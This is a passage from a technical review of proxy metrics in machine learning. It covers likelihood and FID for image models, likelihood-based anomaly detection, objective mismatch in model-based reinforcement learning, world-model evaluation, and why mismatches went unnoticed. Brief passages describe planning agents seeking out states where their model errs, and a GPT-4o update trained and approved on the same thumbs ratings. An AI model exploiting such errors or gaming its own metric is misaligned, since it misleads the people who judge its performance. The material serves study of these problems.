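Some models can generate images but can't readily provide a likelihood. The best known are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. To compare them with other models, researchers used *Parzen-window estimates*. They typically drew 10,000 images from a model, placed a small Gaussian around each, and calculated the log-likelihood of test images under the average of these Gaussians.

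Theis and colleagues found that this estimate was far from the true value even with 6-by-6-pixel patches and a very large number of samples. It also ranked models badly. The table shows some results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Source of the pictures | Parzen estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| GAN | 225 |
| Real training images | 243 |
| GMMN+AE, a neural network | 282 |
| k-means | 313 |

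The k-means model sorts the training images into 10,000 clusters and outputs the average image of a random cluster. It can produce only those 10,000 images, so its true log-likelihood on any others is minus infinity, yet it gets a higher Parzen estimate than real digits do. This is probably because k-means places its averages as close as possible to the training images, and the Parzen estimate is higher when a model's images are closer to the test images.

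### Diffusion models and simple pictures

Later models can estimate likelihood much better, but their estimates still don't identify the best pictures. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) took 12,000 images from a diffusion model and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. This favoured simple images with clean backgrounds, regardless of quality. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered diffusion models towards images of unusually high likelihood and got cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood. On a collection of face photographs, they found a 97% correlation between the likelihood estimates and the amount of information in the image.

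### House numbers among photographs of objects

A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will assign one of its categories to any image, including a picture of a house number. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed training a density model on the same data and rejecting any input to which it assigns a low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a *normalizing flow*. Such a model turns images into Gaussian noise by reversible steps, which makes the exact likelihood easy to compute. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and then gave it SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. When likelihood is measured in bits, fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

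| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

The gap between the new CIFAR-10 images and the house numbers is about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats, over the 3,072 values in each image. Two other types of model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers.

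*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUC of 0.083 for Glow on CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, meaning that the CIFAR-10 image had the higher likelihood in only about 8% of pairs. Rejecting high likelihoods instead of low ones would not help in general, because the same model correctly gave random noise a lower likelihood than every CIFAR-10 image.

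Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the house numbers in SVHN and the images in CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but that the house numbers vary less around them, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever the model's parameters. Making the images in either collection greyer also raised their likelihood.

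### High density where nothing falls

A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how a point can have a very high density and still almost never occur. Let each coordinate have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The log-density at a point $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 - 500\log 2\pi ,$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance from the centre. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is close to 1,000 and samples lie near a radius of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. Nearly all fall between 29 and 34. At the centre the first term is 0 instead of −500, so the centre is 500 nats more likely than a typical sample. Almost nothing falls near it because probability is density times volume, and there is very little volume there. In 1,000 dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$.

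The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the *typical set*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that images of house numbers lie outside this set, like the centre of the Gaussian. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates them. Their test compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of images with that of the training data, and flags the batch if the difference is too large in either direction.

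When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It failed when Glow was trained on celebrity faces and the batches came from CIFAR-10, because the two sets of likelihoods almost coincided. The test also needs several images from the same source, but in a hospital a single odd scan arrives among normal ones.

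*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model can assign high likelihood to simple out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, images yet almost never generate them. Simple images can vary in fewer independent ways, so they occupy a thinner region of the space of all images. Even if the model's density there is high, the region can have a tiny total probability, because probability depends on volume as well as density. The paper's detector therefore accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the model's density around it extends in enough directions.

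Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued instead that the models are wrong. If no house number could occur among photographs of objects, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that the collections are completely separate, because even slight Gaussian noise in the pixels would make both densities positive everywhere. But a positive density can still be tiny, so this doesn't show that a perfect model would give house numbers a higher density than photographs of objects.

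### Correcting for simplicity

Serrà and colleagues measured the complexity of an image by the size of its losslessly compressed file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, this size had a correlation below −0.9 with the log-likelihood across a dozen image collections. They therefore subtract it:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x) ,$$

where both terms are in bits per dimension and a higher $S$ means a less familiar image. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits for a photograph of a horse and 2.4 for a house number, while an ordinary compressor needs 5.0 and 3.0. The scores are −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number is now the odder of the two. In their tests with Glow, the AUC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950.

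*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a second model instead of a compressor. This model is trained on copies of the training data with some values changed at random, which destroys the objects but keeps general properties such as the amount of empty background. The score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. With this score, the AUC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose from 0.095 to 0.931.

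Ren and colleagues had started with a problem in biology, recognising DNA from bacteria that nobody had identified when the model was trained. Likelihood alone had an AUC of 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. The likelihood ratio raised the AUC to 0.755, a much smaller gain than for images. They also tuned the method using examples of other unfamiliar data, which a user may not have.

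These corrections can introduce new failures. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares them using a model trained on pictures of clothing. The paper proposes a rival method, but its AUCs still show that the corrections perform unevenly.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
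| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

### Why a perfect density is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh argue that low density would not reliably identify anomalies even if a model matched the true distribution exactly. Density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on how one describes the data. Suppose the sides of square tiles are equally likely to be any length up to 2 cm. All tiles then have the same density when described by side length, but when they are described by area, a tile with a 0.5 cm side has three times the density of one with a 1.5 cm side. The tiles are the same, and either description can be calculated from the other.

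Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable reversible change in how data are represented can give the points almost any ranking by density. One such change makes the density the same everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor the typical-set test can flag anything. Detection by density may still work on ordinary image formats, since nobody chooses them to defeat a detector. But its success depends on the representation, and people rarely choose pixel values with anomalies in mind.

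A ratio of two densities avoids this problem, because a change of description multiplies both by the same factor. But using a ratio requires choosing the second density, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that plain likelihood is the best possible detector if the unfamiliar data are spread uniformly. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies, however, that data that are uniform in one description will not be uniform in another.

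### Likelihood-based detection in 2026

For raw images, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still describes the likelihood of deep generative models as unreliable for detecting anomalies. It instead tests whether the noise that a flow recovers from an image looks like a Gaussian sample. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most earlier remedies for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from every part of the model and compares whole batches.

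Likelihood detects anomalies much better in tables of measurements, such as medical or financial records, than in images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a flow's likelihood with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. Likelihood had the highest average AUC, 0.858, ahead of 0.836 for the next best. They count likelihood as failing on a dataset only if most other methods do clearly better, so datasets where nearly all methods do poorly don't count. They attribute the difference from images to the number of values and how closely they are related. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and its neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

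When computed on features that other networks had extracted from images, likelihood had the highest AUC of seven methods on all five image collections, from 0.95 on CIFAR-10 down to 0.58 on SVHN. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from using pixels, though features don't make every case easy.

### The Fréchet inception distance

For judging generated pictures, the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) became the standard score. It needs only samples, so it works for GANs too. Researchers pass real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify the everyday photographs in a collection called ImageNet, and record the values in one of its last layers. They fit a Gaussian to each set of values and calculate the distance between the two, as *Enhanced Balancing GAN* (2020) defines it:

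$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the means for real and generated images, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula becomes $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where σ is the standard deviation. If real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a model that always makes the same average picture has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, for an FID of 4. So the score penalises a lack of variety as well as unrealistic pictures. The model that outputs 99% noise would also score badly, but a model that replays a large set of training images would score very well.

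### FID on medical images

Medical researchers widely adopted FID, according to *medigan* (2022), which describes a library of models that generate medical images. *Enhanced Balancing GAN* uses it instead of an older score because FID compares generated scans with real scans rather than with ImageNet. But the features FID compares still come from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains no medical images. *Evaluating the Clinical Realism of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2020) notes that FID is suitable only if those features represent medical images adequately.

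*Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023) gives evidence for using ImageNet features. The researchers trained sixteen GANs on four types of medical image and calculated Fréchet distances with eleven feature networks, some trained on ImageNet and some on medical images. They also asked people to tell real images from generated ones. The ImageNet networks ranked the GANs consistently with human judgement, while the medically trained networks were less reliable. The researchers highlight a significant correlation with experts for SwAV, another network trained on ImageNet, so the result supports training on everyday photographs more than it supports using Inception in particular.

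In *Three-dimensional Bone Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), two experts rated 64 synthetic bone scans from 1 to 5. Their ratings showed no clear correlation with a realism score based on Inception features and a fairly clear correlation with one based on a medically trained network, though neither score matched the ratings closely. The realism score rates single images, whereas FID compares whole sets, so Inception features could fail at rating single images and still rank models correctly through FID. The medical network was also built for three-dimensional images, which may explain part of its advantage.

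*Evaluating the Performance of StyleGAN2-ADA on Medical Images* (2022) warns that if another network replaces Inception, the resulting distance can't be compared with published FIDs, and that developers who design their own metric may bias the results. *medigan* therefore considers both FID and how well the synthetic images work in a later task. For example, a team could train a tumour detector on synthetic scans and test it on real ones.

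## Prediction likelihood in models used for control

A robot can also use a likelihood-trained model to decide what to do. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, an agent receives rewards for doing its task well and learns to predict the effects of its actions, so it can compare plans before carrying one out. Developers usually train the predictor on the likelihood of the next step, but the agent needs a high total reward over many steps. A predictor with a better likelihood can therefore lead to worse plans.

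### Two separate objectives

Let $s$ be the state of the world, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, $a$ an action and $s'$ the state that follows. Training and planning then solve two different problems:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i), \qquad \max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} E_{p_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The first problem is to fit the predictor $p_\theta$ to recorded steps, and it does not involve the reward $r$. The second is to find the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward.

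*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) traces this arrangement to system identification, where engineers fit a model of a machine to measurements and then use it to design a controller. The approach assumes practically unlimited data covering every situation, and a model that is accurate in all of them and so suits any task. A learning agent, however, is supposed to manage with few trials, and most of its data come from the states it passes through on the way to its goal.

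### Nine irrelevant variables

Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop within 2 cm of the right distance from a shelf. It predicts ten quantities: its distance from the shelf and the positions of nine paper labels that flutter in the draught. Two predictors have errors that follow a bell curve, and both estimate the size of their errors correctly.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error for each label | 1 cm | 10 cm |
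| Typical error for the distance | 10 cm | 1 cm |
| Negative log-likelihood | 16.5 | 34.9 |
| Chance of stopping in the right place | 16% | 95% |

A has a much better likelihood because it is more accurate on nine of the ten variables, but B is the better choice for the robot. A large enough network with enough data could predict all ten accurately, so the conflict arises when the predictor has to give up accuracy on some of them. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes the same problem in driving, where the usual training objectives reward a model for reproducing leaves as faithfully as traffic lights.

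### How errors grow over a plan

To plan several steps ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the predictor, so later predictions start from slightly wrong states. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the error can grow geometrically, at a rate set by the predictor's *Lipschitz constant* $K$. This is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. If each step adds an error of at most $e$, the error after $n$ steps is at most

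$$e\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

With an error of 1 mm per step and a plan of 25 steps, the limit on the accumulated error is 5 mm for $K=0.8$, 25 mm for $K=1$ and 470 mm for $K=1.2$. A one-step test would give all three predictors the same score.

Planning can also make rare prediction errors matter more. The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, which may be high only because the prediction is wrong. *Mismatched No More* points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes. An agent may also do well with an inaccurate model if its actions never expose the errors.

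### Objective mismatch

Lambert and colleagues named the problem *objective mismatch* and measured it on two simulated tasks, cartpole (moving a cart to keep a pole balanced on it) and half-cheetah (making a two-legged body run). They trained 1,000 predictors for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, let an agent plan with each one, and averaged the agent's reward over ten trials. They compared that average with the predictor's log-likelihood on three kinds of data.

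| Data used to compute the likelihood | Correlation with reward, cartpole | Correlation with reward, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states and actions | -0.06 | 0.19 |

The second row is closest to normal practice, since developers usually have data from the agent's own runs. Likelihood helps somewhat there, but not enough to choose a predictor reliably. The low correlations in the third row are less surprising, because these samples overlap little with the predictors' training data. The 0.07 correlation for expert runs, which later surveys often quote, partly reflects half-cheetah trials that failed early and could not recover.

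Likelihood was also a poor guide to when to stop training. On cartpole, the reward peaked and then fell while the loss on held-out data was still slowly improving. Lambert and colleagues found a slightly better correlation between likelihood and reward when they computed likelihood on whole runs instead of randomly mixed steps, where a single outlier can dominate a batch.

In another experiment, researchers deliberately built a predictor that had a good likelihood but led to poor control. They started with a cartpole predictor that earned a reward of 176 out of a maximum of 180. A search algorithm then adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood got worse. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. The planned actions barely changed except at one point in the run. The experiment shows that a good likelihood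 does not rule out poor control, but it does not show that ordinary training often produces such predictors.

As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave training examples less weight the further they were from the best path through the task:

$$\text{weighted loss} = c\,e^{-d}\times\text{ordinary loss},$$

where $d$ is the distance from that path and $c$ is a constant. On cartpole, this helped the agent learn from small datasets but made results more variable with larger ones. Training only on examples very close to the path made control worse, because the agent couldn't recover when it strayed. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance, which is what the agent is trying to find. Weighting examples by their immediate reward would avoid this, but it would favour states near the goal and neglect the route to them.

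### Four families of solutions

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers and sorts their solutions into four families.

*Distribution correction* keeps likelihood as the training objective but reweights the training examples. Most of these methods give more weight to situations that the agent's current behaviour leads to, and update the weights as that behaviour changes, so they don't require knowledge of the best path.

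*Control as inference* treats learning the predictor and choosing actions as a single probabilistic inference problem. In some versions, a single objective measures both how good the outcomes are and how well the predictor matches the real world. The resulting predictors tend to be optimistic, which can speed up learning by drawing the agent towards promising states.

*Differentiable planning* makes the planner part of the program being trained. This makes it possible to calculate how a small change to the predictor would affect the agent's results, and to adjust the predictor accordingly. It is the most direct solution, but Lambert and colleagues noted that these methods had proved hard to scale to complex systems.

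The largest family, *value equivalence*, judges a predictor by whether it gives the right values for actions.

### Value-aware training

The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. Rewards further in the future usually count for less, by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step. The agent compares actions by

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')] .$$

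If the agent already knows the reward function, the predictor affects only the last term. *Value-aware model learning* therefore trains it to get that term right:

$$\text{loss} = \left(E_{s'\sim p_\theta}[V(s')] - E_{s'\sim p}[V(s')]\right)^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the real distribution of next states. In the warehouse, the value depends on the distance to the shelf, so errors about the labels cost nothing.

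A predictor can have zero loss without describing the world correctly. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. If the predictor always forecasts some other state worth 5, the agent still gets the correct value for the action, even if the action can never lead to that state.

$V$ is unknown when the agent starts learning, so the first version of the method, from 2017, trained the predictor against the worst case among many possible value functions. This made the optimisation hard. A 2018 version, IterVAML, uses the agent's latest estimate of $V$ instead. The game-playing program MuZero uses a related loss, which trains its model to predict rewards and values without requiring it to reproduce the board. MuZero did at least as well as its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi.

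Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a flaw in the usual way of computing these losses, which compares the value of one state drawn from the predictor with the value of the state that actually followed. In the example above, a predictor with the correct probabilities has an average squared difference of 50, because the two values often differ. The predictor that always forecasts a state worth 5 has an average of 25, so the loss favours it over the correct one.

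The extra 25 is the variance of the values that the correct predictor forecasts. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from several draws and subtract it, so that both predictors score 25. In simulated tests, the correction clearly helped a MuZero-style method with humanoids but made less difference with dogs. The researchers also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a predictor that gives a single forecast can always produce the right expected values. Even so, predictors that gave probabilities worked better for the dogs, although the simulator had no randomness.

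### The case for plain likelihood

Training a predictor on likelihood requires no reward, so developers can do it before choosing a task and reuse the predictor for other tasks. Lambert and colleagues tested this with cartpole. A predictor trained while the agent balanced the pole near the centre also worked for nearby positions, but performance fell at positions further away, where the predictor had seen little data. There is less reason to expect a value-aware predictor to work even nearby. When two states are possible, it might always forecast a third whose value equals their average on the original task. If a new task makes the two possible states worth 10 and 20, the forecast state could be worth anything.

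Value-aware training also approaches ordinary prediction as the number of tasks grows. Wei and colleagues describe a result by Grimm and colleagues, who required the predictor to give the right values for a set of behaviours and value functions. As that set grows, fewer predictors qualify, until only the true description of the world is left.

There is a theoretical guarantee for likelihood as well. If $\varepsilon$ is the average KL divergence between the real and predicted next states, and the agent behaves as it did when the data were collected, the error in its predicted total reward is at most

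$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. A perfect predictor therefore gives perfect estimates. But with γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, guaranteeing an error below 10, a tenth of the maximum total, takes a divergence of about 0.0000005 nats. The bound also gets worse as the agent changes its behaviour, which it must do to improve.

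Value-aware methods have mostly helped in experiments when the predictor was too small to model everything or when the task included distracting variables. One method in the survey reached solutions similar to those from likelihood training with large networks, and better ones with small networks. Another, designed to make policy updates accurate, handled irrelevant variables better than likelihood training in a simple control problem but only matched it on simulated robots. Voelcker and colleagues still had to add a loss for predicting the model's internal representation of the next state to get beyond trivial results with the humanoids.

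The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists objective mismatch first among the limitations of model-based reinforcement learning. Two papers from November 2026 address it differently. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* trains a compact representation that leaves out details irrelevant to the task, and reports the highest average reward on a benchmark with distractors. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* keeps probabilistic prediction and needs no value function, but replaces the likelihood with losses suited to predictions over many steps.

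### Learned video simulators

Many recent predictors, called *world models*, generate video of what a robot would see after an action. Developers often judge them by visual quality scores such as FID. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has run into objective mismatch again without using existing tools for dealing with it. They accept visual quality as a target for models meant to make videos, but consider it weak evidence that a model can guide a robot.

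An *open-loop* test compares a predicted video with a recorded one. In a *closed-loop* test, an agent acts on the predictions, and its actions determine what it sees next. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a closed-loop benchmark in which an agent proposes several plans, generates a video of each, carries out the most promising one and then plans again. The table compares agents based on the same vision-language model, with and without a world model.

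| Task | Without a world model | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Handling objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The gain with the robot arm was four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues think the gain was small because contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. A weaker agent gained much more from a world model on the same kind of task, rising from 24.0% to 44.7%.

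Attractive video did not guarantee success. On the recognition task, Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, reached 58.3% as released, while SVD, with 1.5 billion, reached 61.0% after further training on examples of actions and the views that followed. Success rose with controllability, which the researchers measure by how closely the predicted views match the real ones. Since this is a measure of prediction accuracy, the result is evidence against judging a world model by how good its video looks, but not against judging it by how accurate its predictions are.

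*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged 16 measures of video quality for each of 14 world models. The combined score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the videos' usefulness for training robots and 0.360 with success in planning actions. The last two figures are imprecise because the researchers tested only six models in these roles, on two tasks. All six planned poorly, with best success rates of 20% on one task and 35% on the other, compared with 77% and 66% for an ordinary robot policy (a program that chooses actions directly).

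World models may be more useful for testing policies than for planning. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between success rates in its simulator and real success rates across 12 combinations of policy and task. Ctrl-World, a rival model, had a correlation of only 0.33, although it had agreed well with a conventional simulator when Shang and colleagues used it to compare five versions of one policy. A world model that ranks one set of policies correctly may therefore fail on another.

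A simulator can also overestimate success even when its results correlate highly with real ones. Before ProWorld's developers added examples of failure to the training data, the line fitted to their results predicted an 18% success rate in the simulator for a policy that never succeeds in reality. Adding failures lowered this to 11%, while the correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests for this weakness directly by checking whether policies fail in the same way and at the same stage in a world model as in the reference environment.

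These tests use policies chosen in advance. An agent that optimises its plans inside a world model may find errors that none of those policies would encounter. To detect such errors, Yu and colleagues propose measuring the gap between the predicted and real rewards of plans optimised in the world model. Of roughly forty recent works they examined, about a dozen tested whether a world model ranks policies correctly, and essentially none measured this gap.

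## Why the mismatches went unnoticed, and how the cases differ

The table compares the ten cases. In weather forecasting, squared error was already the field's own metric, but it was new as a training loss.

| Case | What travelled | Assumption that failed | How researchers found out | Years from adoption to first direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis and imaging | Metric | All errors do equal harm | Checked alerts against hospital records | 3, for Epic's sepsis model (2018–2021) |
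| Computer code | Metric | Similar text does the same thing | Had a developer grade translated code | At most 17 (2002–2019) |
| Radiology reports | Metric | One wrong word does little harm | Had radiologists count errors | At most 21 (2002–2023) |
| Search for language models | Metric | The reader starts at the top and stops early | Compared scores with the models' answers | Start unclear; tested by 2025 |
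| Feeds and chatbots | Both | People click on what they value | Asked users | Under 1, at Facebook (2018) |
| Weather | Loss | Users want the average outcome | Measured the detail missing from forecasts | 0, for GraphCast (2022) |
| New materials | Both | A smaller average error means better choices | Worked out stability from predicted energies | Start unclear; tested by 2020 |
| Protein fitness | Both | A better fit to natural sequences predicts fitness better | Compared predictions with laboratory measurements | About 5 (2017–2022) |
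| Images and anomalies | Both | Good pictures and familiar inputs have a high likelihood | Gave a model photographs of house numbers | 24, for anomalies (1994–2018) |
| Control | Loss | Better predictions mean better plans | Let agents plan with thousands of predictors | Start unclear; tested by 2020 |

The last column is approximate because adoption seldom has a clear date. For code and radiology, the count starts at BLEU's invention in 2002, so the real delays were shorter. For anomaly detection, the 24 years start at Bishop's proposal, but for most of that time nobody could train a good density model of photographs.

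Six explanations could account for the delays. Some rest on surveys or experiments, others mostly on conjecture, and none fits all ten cases.

### The validation study stays behind

BLEU's inventors compared it with human judgements of translations, but the researchers who took it to code did not at first repeat the comparison.

Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*. They read 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. Of the 102 that evaluated a program that generates text, 98 used automatic metrics and 53 also had people judge the output. Only a minority of papers related the two sets of results, even informally.

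The researchers also recorded why each paper used its metrics. In 486 cases (77%) the paper gave no reason, and in 65 it said it was following earlier work. Papers justified a metric by its agreement with human judgement only five times.

Some of these omissions may be harmless. A team might use a metric to check fluency and human judges to check facts, and the two needn't agree. But a reader can't tell whether the team planned this unless the paper explains its choice.

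The result of a validation study can also depend on its design. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, compared three metrics with human ratings of nine systems that turn data into sentences. For single sentences, every metric correlated significantly with every human rating, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.73. For whole systems, only one of the nine correlations was significant, partly because there were only nine systems. A researcher could cite either result, depending on whether they want to find bad sentences or choose a system.

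The survey is good evidence that checks are rare in language generation, and the two BLEU cases fit this explanation well. The protein fitness case doesn't, because biologists compared likelihood with laboratory measurements from early on. Those comparisons showed that likelihood worked as a score, but not that it would keep improving as models fitted natural sequences better.

### Training and evaluation use the same quantity

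Developers who train a model to improve a score and then judge it by that same score have no independent sign of problems. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this *metric interference* in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* and measure it in translation. For each English sentence, they had a model write 20 Chinese translations and used a metric to choose the one most similar to the rest. The table compares the chosen translations with the model's ordinary output. COMET and BLEURT, unlike ChrF and BLEU, are neural networks trained to score translations.

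| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | ChrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

Choosing translations with any of the neural metrics gave the highest score on that metric but lowered the other three scores. Choosing by BLEU left all four scores about the same. In ordinary comparisons, a gain of more than one COMET point would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider this an overestimate when COMET was also used to choose the translations. In a separate set of translations with human ratings, COMET scores were again too high for a system that had used COMET.

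The drop in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Earlier studies found that people usually prefer translations chosen by a good neural metric, so a real improvement and an inflated score can occur together, and it is hard to tell how much of the gain is real.

Evaluating with a different metric helps less than one might expect, because the two metrics may be similar. COMET and BLEURT, for example, have similar designs and training data, and their scores for single translations have a correlation of 0.75. In three of the language directions tested, choosing translations by either metric raised the scores on both. Pombal and colleagues therefore use several other metrics, and systems that hadn't used COMET, to estimate the score COMET would have given a translation without interference. On most language pairs, this adjusted score ranked translations and systems more accurately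 than COMET itself.

A mismatch can go unnoticed when the same measure is used both to train a system and to evaluate it. In the GPT-4o update, for example, thumbs ratings helped both to train the model and to approve its release. There is experimental evidence, at least from translation, that optimizing for a metric inflates its scores. But this doesn't explain the case of control, where developers could always see how much reward their agents earned, yet objective mismatch had no name until 2020.

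### Proxy and target agree while systems differ widely

A metric that easily separates terrible systems from good ones may be little help in separating two good ones. Psychologists call this problem *range restriction*. For example, a university checking whether its admission test predicts grades has grades only for the students it admitted, who all scored well, so the correlation comes out too low.

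Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give Thorndike's formula for estimating the full correlation from the restricted one. Solved the other way round, it is

$$r = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{u^2\rho^2 + 1 - \rho^2}} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across all systems, $r$ is the correlation within the narrower group, and $u$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the proxy scores in that group divided by their spread across all systems. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.9 with quality across all systems, and the best systems have only a fifth of the full spread. Then

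$$r = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{\sqrt{0.0324 + 0.19}} = \frac{0.18}{0.472} \approx 0.38 .$$

With half the spread, the correlation would be 0.72, even though the metric is as accurate as before. Its random error, the 0.19 under the square root, stays the same while the real differences between systems shrink. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that the error is equally large everywhere along the line.

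In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for this effect in a 2019 translation competition. They removed systems whose human ratings were far from the median and recalculated the correlation between BLEU and the ratings.

| Translation | Systems | Removed | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Kazakh | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to German | 22 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
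| Lithuanian to English | 11 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The drop was much larger for a metric called YiSi-2, whose correlation on English to German fell from 0.92 to -0.01 when two bad systems were removed. Those two systems had produced nearly all of the original correlation. In the Gujarati case the correlation rose, which can happen when a metric scores the outlier wrongly.

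Mathur and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics fail specifically on good systems, because four systems of similar quality can produce almost any correlation by chance. For German-to-English translation, BLEU agreed perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation with them on the top four was -1.

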